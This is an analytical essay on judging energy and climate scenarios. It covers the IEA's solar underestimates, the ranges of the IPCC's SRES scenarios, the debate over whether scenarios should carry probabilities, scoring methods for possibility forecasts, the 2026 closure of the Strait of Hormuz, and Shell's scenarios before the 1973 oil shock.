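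Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues used this link in 2020 to grade climate projections published since the 1970s. They first compared projected and observed warming directly. Then, to correct for emissions and other influences that differed from what the modellers had assumed, they compared the warming per unit of *forcing*, the extra energy that those influences trap.

In an invented case, a model from the 1980s assumes that forcing will rise by 1.8 watts per square metre and projects 0.9°C of warming. Actual forcing rises by only 1.2, and the world warms by 0.6°C, so the projection is 50% too high. But the model and the world both warm by 0.5°C for each unit of forcing, so the whole error is scenario deviation, caused by the wrong forcing assumption.

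Most of the projections were consistent with the observed warming, and the agreement improved after correcting for actual forcing. A well-known 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues overestimated the warming. Much of the excess came from gases such as methane and chlorofluorocarbons, which increased more slowly than the scenario assumed, partly because governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons. The policy-change defence therefore largely succeeds for that projection. The correction relies on warming being roughly proportional to forcing over a few decades, and on good estimates of past forcing, which are uncertain for air pollution. Nobody has an equally reliable relationship between government policy and solar installations.

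### Did new policies cause the IEA's solar misses?

The IEA usually answers critics of its solar figures by saying that it was not forecasting. Its defenders add that the figures were low because governments later did more than the scenarios assumed. In terms of the formula, they attribute almost all of the miss to scenario deviation.

Michael Levi, an energy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes the best case that such a projection is not necessarily wrong. In *Why We Fail to Correctly Project Renewable Energy Growth*, he points out that the IEA and the American government's Energy Information Administration had to model a future with no changes in policy. Renewable energy then grew because policy changed. His evidence is American wind power. Installations dropped close to zero in each year that a federal tax credit expired, and the modellers had to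 assume that the credit would not exist. A projection of very few new turbines without the credit may have been about right.

Policy still has a large effect. In 2025 the IEA cut its forecast of renewable growth to 2030 from 5,500 to 4,600 GW, mainly because the United States was ending tax incentives early and changing other rules, according to RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook as US policy shifts* (2025). Glen Peters, who has written about RCP8.5 with Hausfather, told Energy Monitor, a trade publication, that the agency could not have known that countries would strengthen their climate policies.

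But the IEA publishes a new outlook every year, and each central scenario starts with the policies in place at the time. If new subsidies between 2010 and 2015 explain why the 2010 edition was too low, the 2015 edition should have included them and been more accurate.

The 2010 edition projected 180 GW of solar capacity for 2024, but the world reached that level in January 2015, according to RenewEconomy's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth*. Breyer (2015), in *Why does the IEA keep underestimating solar and wind?*, pointed out that the 2015 edition's New Policies Scenario assumed average installations of about 34 GW a year, when the industry expected to install at least 50 GW in 2015. Auke Hoekstra, the critic quoted earlier, graphed successive outlooks, and Koomey found the same pattern there. Each edition raised its starting point to match the latest installations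 and then projected that they would stay flat.

The longest comparison, published in 2025 by Gabriel Lopez, Yousef Pourjamal and Christian Breyer, covers every edition from 1993 to 2022. Lopez, Breyer and a colleague also summarised it in pv magazine. Besides the solar underestimates already described, they found that the IEA's projections of total energy demand had been largely accurate, so the agency's models failed where a young technology was growing quickly but not everywhere.

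Repeated misses alone do not refute the defence. Governments might have strengthened their support soon after each edition appeared, making every miss a new case of scenario deviation. That would require a new policy surprise every year, nearly always in the same direction, which is possible because many governments were becoming more ambitious. Stronger evidence therefore has to come from within the projections themselves.

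The flat line conflicts with what analysts knew about costs. Koomey notes that the cost of a solar panel has fallen by 20 to 25% with each doubling of cumulative production. Suppose the world has 500 GW of solar power and adds 100 GW a year for twenty years. It ends with 2,500 GW, which is about 2.3 doublings, so panels become 40 to 49% cheaper. Yet in the flat scenario, annual additions don't rise in response. That could happen if grids could not absorb more solar power, and Koomey suspects that the IEA's model contained a limit of this kind. But he sees no reason why such a limit should take effect in the first year of every edition, when it had done little to slow growth until then.

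The IEA also got some present costs wrong, and no future policy can explain those errors. pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* reports a complaint from the Energy Watch Group, a non-profit based in Germany, that the IEA assumed investment costs for solar between 2025 and 2040 that the industry had already achieved in 2015. Five years later the IEA cut its own estimates of the cost of solar electricity by 20 to 50%, depending on the region, in a single edition. Carbon Brief's *Solar is now cheapest electricity in history, confirms IEA* (2020) attributes the change to the outlook team's new analysis of the cost of capital, which is what developers pay for the money to build. Government price guarantees can lower that cost, so policy has some influence on the figure, but the IEA was correcting its estimate, not recording new guarantees.

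An evaluator could count those costs among the scenario's assumptions and so classify the error as scenario deviation. The IEA's particular defence would still fail, because the error would have nothing to do with governments changing their policies.

The normative scenarios provide the most useful test because they assume stronger climate policies than the world adopted. Under those policies, the world should have installed at least as much solar power as it did. In the formula, T(a) is at least as large as T(r), so scenario deviation is zero or positive. Suppose a net-zero scenario shows 300 GW for some year, and the world installs 400 GW with weaker policies. The observed deviation is −100 GW. Since scenario deviation cannot be negative, miscalibration must be −100 GW or lower, and we can conclude this without estimating T(a).

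The same reasoning applies to solar additions, which, as Pielke pointed out, far exceeded the IEA's normative scenarios. Lopez and colleagues compare actual additions with the net-zero scenario in the 2022 edition, where annual additions peak at 657 GW in 2040. The world added 593 GW in 2024, already 90% of that peak, without having adopted the policies of a net-zero path.

The test has weaknesses. A government can neglect its climate targets and still subsidise factories that make solar panels, as China did on a large scale. The real world may therefore have had stronger solar policies than a scenario that was more ambitious overall. The IEA could also say that the solar figure in a net-zero scenario is one way to reach the goal, chosen alongside nuclear power and carbon capture, and not a claim about how much solar those policies would produce. That reply is fair if the developers chose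 the mix on grounds other than cost, but weaker if they chose it partly by cost, because the solar costs they assumed were too high.

Industrial policy doesn't fully justify the defence either. Koomey compared the scenarios in the 2018 edition. Annual solar installations stayed at around 100 GW under the New Policies Scenario and reached about twice that by 2040 under the much more ambitious Sustainable Development Scenario. The IEA's own modelling therefore implied that a large strengthening of policy would roughly double installations, but in 2024 the world reached about six times the New Policies level. If policy explains the whole difference, the model badly underestimated what policy can do. That is also miscalibration, and a serious kind for an agency that wants to show ministers the effects of their choices.

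The IEA's forecasts also came out low. In 2019 it expected the world to add close to 700 GW of solar capacity from 2019 through 2024, according to PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?*. The 593 GW added in 2024 alone was about 85% of that. Since this was a forecast, the IEA cannot defend it by pointing to policy changes. The miss does not show whether the agency misjudged governments or the industry, but it weakens the idea that the scenarios were low only because they were designed to exclude new policies.

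The IEA deserves some allowance, because its critics have interests too. Breyer wrote the 2015 article, led the Energy Watch Group's study and co-wrote the comparison with Lopez. His research group also publishes rival scenarios, with about four times as much solar capacity in 2050 as the IEA's 2022 net-zero scenario. But Pielke agrees with these critics about solar, although he comes from a very different position and objects to the IEA's normative scenarios because they aim for a plateau in energy use. The IEA's mistake was still an error in its model, but it is easier to forgive because others made it too. Jesse Scott of Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, told Energy Monitor that everybody had got solar wrong, "even the most optimistic scenarios", and the head of SolarPower Europe, the industry's lobby group, admitted that it had also underestimated growth.

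In *The gravity of status quo*, a review of the methods behind the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, the economist Mohn (2020) concludes that the outlook is biased towards existing energy sources, which favours fossil fuels. Mohn allows that the bias could be accidental and come from professional caution, which would fit a model that repeatedly projects an end to growth. The IEA has since moved some way towards its critics. Its *World Energy Outlook 2024* states that policies and climate targets "are not the only forces" behind the rise of clean energy, and names strong cost drivers and competition between countries.

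The evidence suggests that new policies caused part of the solar miss and that the model also caused a substantial part. Nobody has yet reliably measured how much each contributed. The IEA is best placed to do this because it has the old models. It could rerun the 2015 edition with the policies that governments had adopted by 2024 and change nothing else. If the rerun gave close to 593 GW of new solar capacity for 2024, the policy-change defence would be largely right. If it gave 100 GW, new policies could not explain the rest of the miss.

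## What does an outcome outside the whole range show?

When an outcome differs from one scenario, the developer can often point to another in the set that came closer. That reply fails if the outcome is higher or lower than every scenario. Whether the developer made a mistake depends on what they claimed for the set, which may be more than anyone claimed for a single scenario.

### What the IPCC claimed for its forty scenarios

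In its Special Report on Emissions Scenarios, the IPCC assigned no probabilities to individual scenarios, but it made stronger claims about all forty together. It wrote that they "exclude only outlying 'surprise' or 'disaster' scenarios in the literature" and that they "encompass the current range of uncertainties" about future greenhouse gas emissions. Neither claim could apply to a single scenario, because both are about the range between the highest and lowest values in the set.

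The claim about the literature is easy to check. The IPCC's forty scenarios ran from just above the 5th percentile of carbon dioxide emissions in its database of earlier scenarios to the 95th. Nothing that happens this century can make that false. But the claim is of limited use to a planner because, as the IPCC warned, a percentile of published scenarios reflects how many studies gave a figure, not how likely the figure is. Many studies had used one of the IPCC's 1992 scenarios as a reference, which may have pulled the published figures towards it.

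The claim about "current" uncertainty concerns what experts knew in 2000. An outcome outside the range would suggest that they knew less than they thought, but would not prove it, since even a good range sometimes misses. Elsewhere in the report, the IPCC made the weaker claim that its four storylines covered "a significant portion" of the uncertainty in the main driving forces. Critics can therefore accurately quote the report as saying "encompass", and defenders can accurately quote "a significant portion".

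Schenk and Lensink (2007), in *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios*, complained that the IPCC never explained why its scenarios were enough to cover the uncertainty. They also objected to the exclusion of new climate policies from all forty scenarios. The IPCC said its terms of reference required this exclusion, but Schenk and Lensink could not find that restriction there. They thought it made some scenarios implausible, such as one in which governments fight acid rain and most other environmental threats but do nothing about global warming.

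This condition makes the range itself a conditional projection. If emissions in 2050 fall below all forty scenarios because governments carried out climate treaties, the miss is scenario deviation. If emissions fall below the range without such policies, or rise above it, the miss can't be defended as scenario deviation.

Nebojsa Nakicenovic and Arnulf Grübler, who both worked on the scenarios, have used outcomes as evidence for them. *IPCC SRES Revisited* was their reply to two critics, Ian Castles and David Henderson, who thought the scenarios assumed implausibly fast growth in poor countries. In it, Nakicenovic and Grübler set out to "validate" the scenarios by comparing them with recent trends in economic growth and emissions. If agreement with those trends counts for the scenarios, disagreement has to count against them.

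An outcome in 2003 would have been weak evidence about 2100, whether it fell inside the scenarios' range or slightly outside it. The IPCC had said that its modelling tools were less suitable for periods of a decade or less. It had also adjusted all forty scenarios to have the same emissions in 2000, so the range had no width at first and widened only with time.

### How often should a range miss?

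A short calculation gives a rough idea of how surprising a miss is. Suppose that the scenario values and the eventual outcome are *exchangeable*, which means that someone who saw all the numbers without labels would have no reason to pick out any one of them as the outcome. With *N* scenarios there are *N* + 1 numbers. The outcome has a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of being the highest and the same chance of being the lowest, so the chance that it falls outside the range is

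2 / (*N* + 1)

| Scenarios in the set | Chance that the outcome falls outside the range |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 6 | 29% |
| 19 | 10% |
| 40 | 5% |

The calculation holds for any distribution of the numbers, as long as there are no ties. The outcome would fall outside the range of the IEA's three main scenarios half the time, even if each scenario were as realistic as the world that followed. A developer would need nineteen scenarios to reduce that to 10%.

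But scenarios are not random draws, partly because developers choose them to be far apart. A teacher who measures four pupils at random will often meet a fifth who is taller or shorter than all of them, but this will seldom happen if she measures the tallest and shortest pupils she can find. The IPCC wanted its four marker scenarios to capture most of the range of the full set, so if the developers chose well, outcomes should fall outside the markers' range less than 40% of the time.

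Shared assumptions have the opposite effect. The IPCC's modelling teams used common assumptions about population and economic output in 26 of the forty scenarios. The IPCC says that those in each family "are not independent of each other", and that the other fourteen are also related within their families. If each of the four families had contained ten near-copies of one scenario, the forty would have had a miss rate near 40%, little better than that of four scenarios, instead of 5%.

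One of the four scenario families, A1, covered most of the emissions range in the literature by itself, from the 95th percentile to just above the 10th, because its developers tried very different energy systems. The forty scenarios are therefore equivalent to more than four independent scenarios but fewer than forty, and nobody can say exactly how many.

Adding scenarios cannot fix a mistake that all the models share. The IEA's 2025 scenarios, for example, all assume the same economic growth, so a long world recession could push energy use below the policy-based ones, even if the IEA added more scenarios with the same growth rate.

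### How much one miss should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader is unsure whether an agency's ranges are good, containing the outcome 90% of the time, or poor, containing it only 50% of the time. A miss has a 50% chance if the ranges are poor and a 10% chance if they are good, so after a miss she should multiply the odds that they are poor by five. If she started with even odds, the chance that the ranges are poor rises from 50% to 83%. If she started with nine-to-one odds that they were good, it rises from 10% to 36%, so she should still trust the agency, though less.

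A hit is weaker evidence than a miss. It has a 90% chance with good ranges and a 50% chance with poor ones, a ratio of 1.8 to 1, so it takes about three hits to cancel one miss. The strength of a miss also depends on the alternative the reader has in mind. If she were choosing between ranges that hold 90% of the time and ranges that hold 80% of the time, a miss would favour the poorer ranges by only two to one.

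Two independent misses would favour the poor ranges by 25 to 1, but misses in the same outlook often have the same cause. Suppose a war pushes oil and gas trade both outside their ranges. After the miss on oil, the miss on gas might have had an 80% chance with good ranges and a 90% chance with poor ones. The gas miss then multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, so the two misses together favour the poor ranges by about 5.6 to 1. Even twenty misses caused by the same war should therefore count as roughly one.

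An evaluator needs many ranges, with different causes of error, to estimate how often ranges hold. The COVID-19 hub had such a record within two years, and its designers had bracketed fourteen of the nineteen conditions that could be checked. But an energy agency has to wait a decade to learn whether its ranges for 2035 held. The agency also has to say how often they should hold, and the IEA and the IPCC do not.

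### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The IPCC's refusal to give probabilities led to an argument in the journal *Nature* in 2001. In May, Stephen Schneider (2001), a climatologist at Stanford University, argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can deal with it. In July, Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur".

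Schneider (2006) later explained his reasons more fully in *Climate Change*. Risk is the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences, so an expert who describes only what could happen leaves out half of the risk, its probability. Schneider accepted that any probability for future events is partly subjective, since nobody can observe how often the twenty-first century turns out a certain way. He still wanted experts to give policymakers their estimates, because policymakers cannot decide which risks are acceptable without some idea of the odds.

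Suppose a sea wall costs $30 million and would prevent $200 million of damage, but only if emissions turn out high. Building it is worthwhile if the chance of high emissions is more than 15%. An official who has a set of "equally valid" scenarios and no probabilities cannot tell whether to build it.

The IPCC (2007) summarised a further argument on Schneider's side, that if experts refuse to give probabilities, decision-makers will supply their own without the techniques experts use to control well-known biases. There is evidence that this happened. Some climate modellers treated the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely so they could calculate probabilities for future warming. Schenk and Lensink also found a writer who was willing to treat the scenario with the heaviest use of fossil fuels as business as usual, and members of the IPCC's own team who called a quite different scenario "dynamics-as-usual".

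On the other side, Grübler and Nakicenovic argued that analysts cannot combine social and economic assumptions freely. As Schenk and Lensink report the argument, an economy with no growth, for example, cannot also have rapid technological change and rising productivity. Drawing growth and innovation rates independently from two probability distributions would produce many futures that make no sense. This is a good objection to independent draws, but an analyst could make the probability of fast innovation depend on growth.

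Their case is stronger where experts disagree about how the system works. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, call this *deep uncertainty*, meaning that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities to put into it, or the values for judging the results. They thought that under these conditions experts' probabilities would describe the world poorly and lead governments to prepare too narrowly. They also expected politicians to believe whichever probabilities suited their existing views, which weakens the hope that expert numbers would replace political ones.

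They proposed starting from a policy instead of a forecast. Analysts use a computer to generate thousands of futures and test the policy in each one. They look for what the futures in which it fails have in common, then for cheap ways to protect the policy in those cases. They ask only at the end how likely the bad futures would have to be for another policy to be better.

The last step therefore still requires a judgement about probability, but an easier one. The official with the sea wall only has to judge whether the probability of high emissions is above 15%. The two sides are also closer than their exchange in *Nature* suggests. Lempert and colleagues admit that their method is in many respects more subjective than Schneider's, because analysts must choose which futures to generate and which failures to accept. They also say that ordinary probabilities are probably more useful where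 science can define the problem well or there are few ways to hedge.

Schenk and Lensink agreed with Schneider that scenarios lose much of their force without some assessment of likelihood, but worried that numerical probabilities would draw attention to the middle of the range. They proposed instead to tell readers openly, in words, when a scenario was extreme. In several of the IPCC's scenarios, income per person in some regions grows by more than 3% a year for a century, which would multiply it about nineteen times. Japan managed 8% a year from 1950 to 1973, but Schenk and Lensink write that growth sustained over half a century had never exceeded 3% a year. They would have labelled the growth of poor countries in one scenario "extremely optimistic", and thought that Castles and Henderson might then not have criticized it.

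Such a label would have helped readers in 2000, but an evaluator would find it hard to test later. If growth reaches 3%, the label "extremely optimistic" might have been a mistake, or something unlikely might have happened. A single forecast of 5% would have the same problem, but with many such forecasts the evaluator could check whether the events happened about 5% of the time.

### What is left if nobody gives probabilities

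Some philosophers of science think that scenarios and climate models can show what is possible even when they cannot show what is probable. Joel Katzav has defended this view of climate models, and Gregor Betz has worked on how to justify such claims of possibility. On this *possibilistic* reading, a developer who publishes a scenario claims only that it could happen.

An outcome outside the set does not refute the claim that each scenario in it was possible, because many things that could have happened did not. It shows that a future missing from the set was also possible, which contradicts the developer only if she said the set was complete.

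| What the developer claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| This scenario could happen | Evidence that it was impossible when published |
| The set covers the published literature | An earlier published scenario outside the range |
| Outcomes fall inside the range 90% of the time | Misses much more often than one time in ten |
| Nothing outside the range can happen | A single outcome outside it |

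Betz contrasts two standards for calling a future possible. Under the first, an analyst counts a future as possible only after showing that it is consistent with what is known. A set built this way lists the futures that somebody has checked, and there may be many others that nobody has checked. Under the second, more permissive standard, the analyst counts every future as possible unless somebody has ruled it out. An outcome outside a set built this way shows that somebody was wrong to rule it out.

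Scenario developers rarely say which standard they used. When the IPCC wrote that its scenarios excluded only surprises and disasters, it came close to the permissive standard, because it presented these exclusions as deliberate and few. But it could still classify almost any miss afterwards as a surprise. To make the claim testable, the IPCC would have had to define "surprise" in 2000.

The possibilistic reading suits a developer who wants to avoid forecasting, but it sets a low standard for scenarios. Many things could happen, including some that no planner should spend time on. An evaluator needs some way to give more credit to a developer who took the right possibilities seriously than to one who listed everything.

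### A scorecard for possibility forecasts

The meteorologist John Lawson proposes such a method for weather forecasts in a draft, *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026). He starts from possibility theory, in which a forecaster gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1 for how compatible it is with the evidence. The numbers need not add up to 1. If the best-supported outcome gets only 0.55, the remaining 0.45 measures the forecaster's *ignorance*, or how much she admits she does not understand the situation. Probabilities cannot express this, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the two teams in a match has to say 50:50, and so does one predicting the next toss of a fair coin she has already tossed a hundred times.

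After the event, the evaluator divides all the numbers by the highest one, so that the forecaster's favourite scores 1. Five measures follow:

- *Depth of truth* is the adjusted number for the outcome that occurred.
- *Diffuseness* is the average of the adjusted numbers over all the outcomes, so it is high if the forecaster spread her support widely.
- *Support margin* is depth of truth minus diffuseness. It is positive if the actual outcome had more support than the average outcome.
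- *Ignorance* is 1 minus the highest original number.
- *Conditional necessity* measures how far the actual outcome was ahead of its nearest rival. It is zero unless the outcome was the forecaster's sole favourite.

Lawson gives three invented forecasts over six levels of storm risk. In one, the confident miss, the forecaster gives 0.85 to no severe weather, 0.10 and 0.05 to the next two levels, and zero to the rest. The second-highest level then occurs. Dividing each probability by 0.85 gives 1, 0.12, 0.06 and three zeros, which average 0.20. The level that occurred was given zero, so the margin is −0.20.

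| | Confident and right | Cautious and right | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Diffuseness | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Support margin | +0.78 | +0.56 | −0.20 |
| Ignorance | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Conditional necessity | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

Unlike a simple count of misses, the scorecard distinguishes a forecaster who was wrong but had admitted ignorance from one who was wrong and confident. It is still at an early stage. Lawson tested it on 800 simulated days, not on real forecasts, and he leaves open whether a forecaster could improve her score by reporting numbers she does not believe. The basic version also ignores the size of a miss, so a forecast that is one level out scores no better than one that is four levels out.

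Scenario developers would have to publish more than they do now before anyone could grade them this way. They would need to say how well the evidence supports each scenario and how much support they are withholding. They would also need a list of outcomes that includes the one that occurs, as Lawson's method assumes, but the most interesting misses for scenario sets are often outcomes that nobody listed.

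### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The Hormuz crisis began about three months after the IEA published its 2025 outlook, and apparently none of that outlook's scenarios assumed a shock like the war that closed the strait.

How far the world has moved outside the 2025 range depends on which quantity is measured. In the 2026 outlook, if the threat to shipping lasts, oil traffic through the strait falls from 20 million barrels a day to possibly under 2 million by 2035, Boston 25 News reports. If the 2025 scenarios all assumed an open strait, as their stated conditions imply, none of them included a drop like this.

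Projected world oil demand has hardly changed by comparison, and the 2026 edition's figure for 2035 under stated policies is close to the 2025 edition's. Even in the IEA's Additional Response Case, where governments react strongly to the crisis, demand in 2035 is about 97 million barrels a day, lower than in either of the 2025 scenarios based on existing or announced policies but still well above the net-zero scenario. Actual demand in 2035 may be quite different from these projections.

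The closure of the strait does not show that any single 2025 scenario was impossible, since each might have happened without the war. It does undermine the IEA's confidence in the findings that all its scenarios shared, because that confidence amounts to a claim that the set was complete. A shared finding that demand for energy services will grow probably still holds, but one that depended on oil and gas continuing to flow through the strait would not.

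The IEA could not fairly call the closure unforeseeable, since governments founded the agency after the oil crisis of 1973–74 and its own 2024 outlook had pointed to the strait as a danger. The better defence is that a long-term outlook is the wrong place to prepare for a sudden loss of supply. The IEA has emergency stocks for that, and in March 2026 it coordinated the release of 400 million barrels, about twenty days of the strait's prewar traffic. That defence is reasonable for the first months of the crisis but weaker for 2035, because the agency now expects the war to "leave lasting marks" on the energy system, and a long-term outlook is meant to cover lasting changes.

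The closure counts as a single miss, however many figures it disturbs, and with three main scenarios one miss would not be very surprising. The 2026 edition includes both a long conflict and a settled one, which makes the IEA less likely to miss this kind of shock again. But that is little evidence that the range is wide enough for the next shock, which may have nothing to do with the Gulf.

### Ranges that cannot miss

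A scenario developer who fears misses can always widen the range. If an agency said electricity would supply between 10% and 90% of the world's final energy in 2035, it would almost certainly be right, but ministers would learn nothing from it.

Statisticians have a standard measure that balances the two dangers for ranges that come with a probability, called the interval score. A 90% range scores its width plus twenty times the distance by which the outcome misses it, and lower is better. Suppose the IEA had claimed 90% confidence for the ranges in its 2026 outlook, and electricity's share in 2035 turned out to be 32%. The range without the net-zero scenario, 28–29%, would score 1 + 20 × 3 = 61. The full range of 28–35% would score 7. A range of 10–90% would score 80, the worst of the three, although it was the most likely to contain the outcome.

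The IEA claims no such confidence, so an evaluator cannot fairly grade it this way. Lawson's support margin can be adapted to ranges without a probability. Treat every outcome inside the range as fully possible and every outcome outside it as impossible. Diffuseness is then the share of all outcomes that the range covers, and the average support margin over many cases is

how often the range contains the outcome − share of outcomes it covers

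Suppose the evaluator considers shares from 20% to 40% and divides them into twenty bands of one percentage point each. The range 28–35% covers seven of them, or 0.35. If ranges of that width contain the outcome 60% of the time, the average margin, which is the hit rate minus the fraction covered, is 0.25. Ranges one point wide cover only 0.05, so they have the same average margin if they contain the outcome 30% of the time. A range of 20–40% always contains the outcome but covers every band, so its margin is zero.

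The score depends on which outcomes the evaluator considers. If she had divided everything from 0% to 100% into equal bands, the 20–40% range would cover only a fifth of them and would score 0.8 if it never missed. A developer could therefore look informative by ruling out absurd futures, such as a world with no electricity. The evaluator has to choose the list of outcomes before she sees the results, and limit it to futures that someone might seriously have expected.

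Lawson considers a subtler way of playing safe, in which a forecaster gives every unlikely outcome a tiny possibility instead of ruling it out. In his examples, this raises the support margin of the confident miss by 0.006 and lowers that of the confident success by 0.004. He concludes that it is not worthwhile, because successes far outnumber disastrous misses in weather forecasting. By the same figures, it would begin to help if about 40% of forecasts were disastrous misses. A developer of long-range scenarios might come closer to that rate than a weather forecaster does, and would then have more reason to give unlikely outcomes some possibility.

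A wide range is also less of a problem for some uses than for others. An engineer deciding how many power lines to build by 2035 needs a narrow range, or at least a sense of which part of a wide one is more likely. An analyst using Lempert and colleagues' method wants thousands of varied futures because she is looking for the ones in which a plan fails. A strange future that exposes a weakness is useful to her even if it is unlikely.

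A wide range can also be informative about causes. The IPCC's A1 scenarios all used the same main assumptions about population and economic growth, but their emissions still covered most of the published range. A planner could learn from this that the choice of energy technologies might matter as much as population, economic growth and energy use combined, though not how high emissions would be. That was useful to know in 2000, whichever path the world then took.

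## How else can a scenario exercise succeed or fail?

Scenario developers who reject accuracy as the test of a scenario need to offer another. Hulme and Dessai (2008), in *Predicting, deciding, learning*, suggest three tests, using the UK national climate scenarios published between 1991 and 2002. Scenarios have predictive success if the future turns out as they described, decision success if people go on to make good decisions, and learning success if people find them engaging and learn from them. The paper also distinguishes the scenarios from the process of making them, because the process may benefit participants even if the scenarios are of little use.

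A set of scenarios can do well on one test and badly on another. Dessai and Hulme (2008), in *How do UK climate scenarios compare with recent observations?*, checked four generations of British scenarios against measurements. Between 1961–1990 and 1978–2007, central England warmed faster than most of the scenarios had projected, especially in summer, though natural variation in such a small region could explain some of the difference. A water company that planned for the projected warming would still have done better than one that planned for none. But if it built reservoirs only for the summers in the scenarios, its plans would have repeated their error. A developer who prefers the decision test therefore can't ignore accuracy altogether.

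### Plausibility and consistency

Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario team in the 1970s, at first accepted any scenario that nobody could rule out by logical reasoning. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), an article by two former Shell employees, reports that he gave up this rule because it let in too many scenarios. Shell's planners kept plausibility as their main standard. An evaluator can judge plausibility without waiting for the outcome, as critics of RCP8.5 did when they compared its coal use with estimates of recoverable coal.

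Scenario developers can also fail by treating too narrow a range of outcomes as plausible. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, describes a Shell study from January 1971 that used probabilities. Its authors apparently could not imagine oil costing more than $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or $3.50 by 1985. Within three years, oil cost about $11 a barrel.

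A scenario is internally consistent if its assumptions can all be true together. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes how his team applied this test to the view of Shell's managers, who in 1972 still expected demand for oil to grow steadily and supply to keep up. The team wrote what they called the "three-miracles" scenario, in which this happened, and worked out what it required. Companies had to find large new reserves in every oil province, though Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30% for each one. (If there were four independent provinces, the chance of succeeding in all four would be 0.3^4, or less than 1%.) Exporting countries had to pump as much as consumers wanted, even if they could not spend the money. No war or accident could interrupt supply, since there would be no spare capacity.

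However, a scenario can be consistent without being useful. Wack's team produced a consistent and varied set in 1971, but Shell's top managers could not use it. The scenarios quantified uncertainties that the managers already knew about, but gave them no way to think about them.

Developers can also make a scenario too consistent. Hughes, Mers and Strachan (2009), in *Review and Analysis of UK and International Low Carbon Energy Scenarios*, looked at 21 studies and found that the scenarios' developers often explained everything in a scenario by a few broad trends. This made the scenarios coherent, but also more uniform than any real society, where people have conflicting aims.

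### What Shell expected before the 1973 oil shock

The usual example of a successful scenario exercise is the one Shell carried out before the 1973 oil shock. In a book marking forty years of its scenarios, Shell (2013) writes that the crisis shocked the global economy but not Shell.

Wack's team started with what the oil-exporting countries wanted. Iran could spend all the money it earned, but the team expected its reserves to start shrinking within about five years, so it would want higher prices more than higher output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil, but full production would earn more than its government could usefully spend, and oil left in the ground might hold its value better than money in the bank. According to Wack, no exporter had both ample reserves and ample use for the income. Meanwhile the importing countries' needs were growing faster every year, so they would soon depend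 on countries that had good reasons to sell them less.

In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two groups. In the A scenarios, oil supply was disrupted around 1975, when the Teheran agreement on exporting governments' share of oil revenue came up for renegotiation. These scenarios differed in how the world responded. In the B scenarios, which included the three miracles, there was enough oil. The team wrote the B scenarios largely to show managers how unlikely their own expectations were.

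| | Shell's scenarios, 1972 to early 1973 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Exporters limit supply in their own interest | Arab exporters impose an embargo during a war with Israel |
| Date | Around 1975 | October 1973 |
| Oil price per barrel | At most $6.15 | About $11 |

The $6.15 comes from Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974. He says it was the price in the highest scenario of the January 1973 scenario book. The sources may define the price slightly differently, which could explain part of the gap. Still, the actual price seems to have been well outside the range in Shell's scenarios, even though they are the best-known success in scenario planning.

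The team was right about the more general point that exporters would soon have the power to raise prices sharply and a reason to use it. But Wack reached this conclusion by a kind of forecasting. He distinguished uncertainties from "predetermined elements", events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet arrived. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, anyone can say that a flood will reach the cities downstream within days. By 1973, he writes, his team saw the disruption as predetermined. It did not know the date, the size of the price rise or how governments would react, "but we knew it would happen".

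That is a forecast without a date or size, and Shell used scenarios for what the forecast left open. The episode is therefore poor evidence for Shell's claim that its 1973 scenarios showed why it is important to imagine plausible futures instead of forecasting probable ones.

Wack was writing twelve years later and may have remembered more certainty than there was. Jefferson describes a Shell paper of May 1973 on what a disruption would do to the world economy, whose authors accepted that their single scenario was "an extreme assumption". Wack uses the image of "the rapids" for the 1973 scenarios, but Jefferson dates it to a report of October 1974. Jefferson had not yet joined the company in 1973, so his account of that year is not first-hand.

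### What the company did about it

Wack admits that although he thought he had won over many of the managers who saw the 1972 scenarios, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them. This persuaded him that a good document was not enough and that scenarios had to change how managers pictured the world. He thinks the 1973 set did better, but adds that the events of October soon convinced any managers who were still unconvinced. It is hard to tell how much of the later change came from the scenarios and how much from the embargo, which every other oil company also experienced.

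The most valuable advice was probably for the refining business, which Wack's team warned would become a low-growth industry. Building too much had cost little while demand was growing fast. For illustration, demand growing at 7% a year catches up with 10% too much capacity in about a year and a half, but at 1% a year it takes nearly ten years. Shell's book says that selling refineries and other installations, or not replacing them, brought gains "running into the billions of dollars". The mechanism is believable, but checking the amount would require estimating what Shell would have built without the scenarios, perhaps from what its competitors built, and how much any company would have cut back once prices had risen.

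Jefferson adds a decision that turned out badly. In 1971 Shell's planners thought that higher oil prices would favour coal and nuclear power, and in one of their scenarios both supplied a much larger share of the world's energy. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which was developing a gas-cooled reactor. It left the venture in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices. Jimmy Davidson, Shell's former head of planning, later recalled that the planners' work had "resulted directly" in the company's investments in coal and nuclear power. The reactor investment therefore counts against the scenarios if the refineries count in their favour.

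A decision can't be judged by its outcome alone, because a sensible investment can lose money. Jefferson says that some people at the time saw clear warnings about the long construction times of nuclear plants, which is better evidence of a mistake than the outcome.

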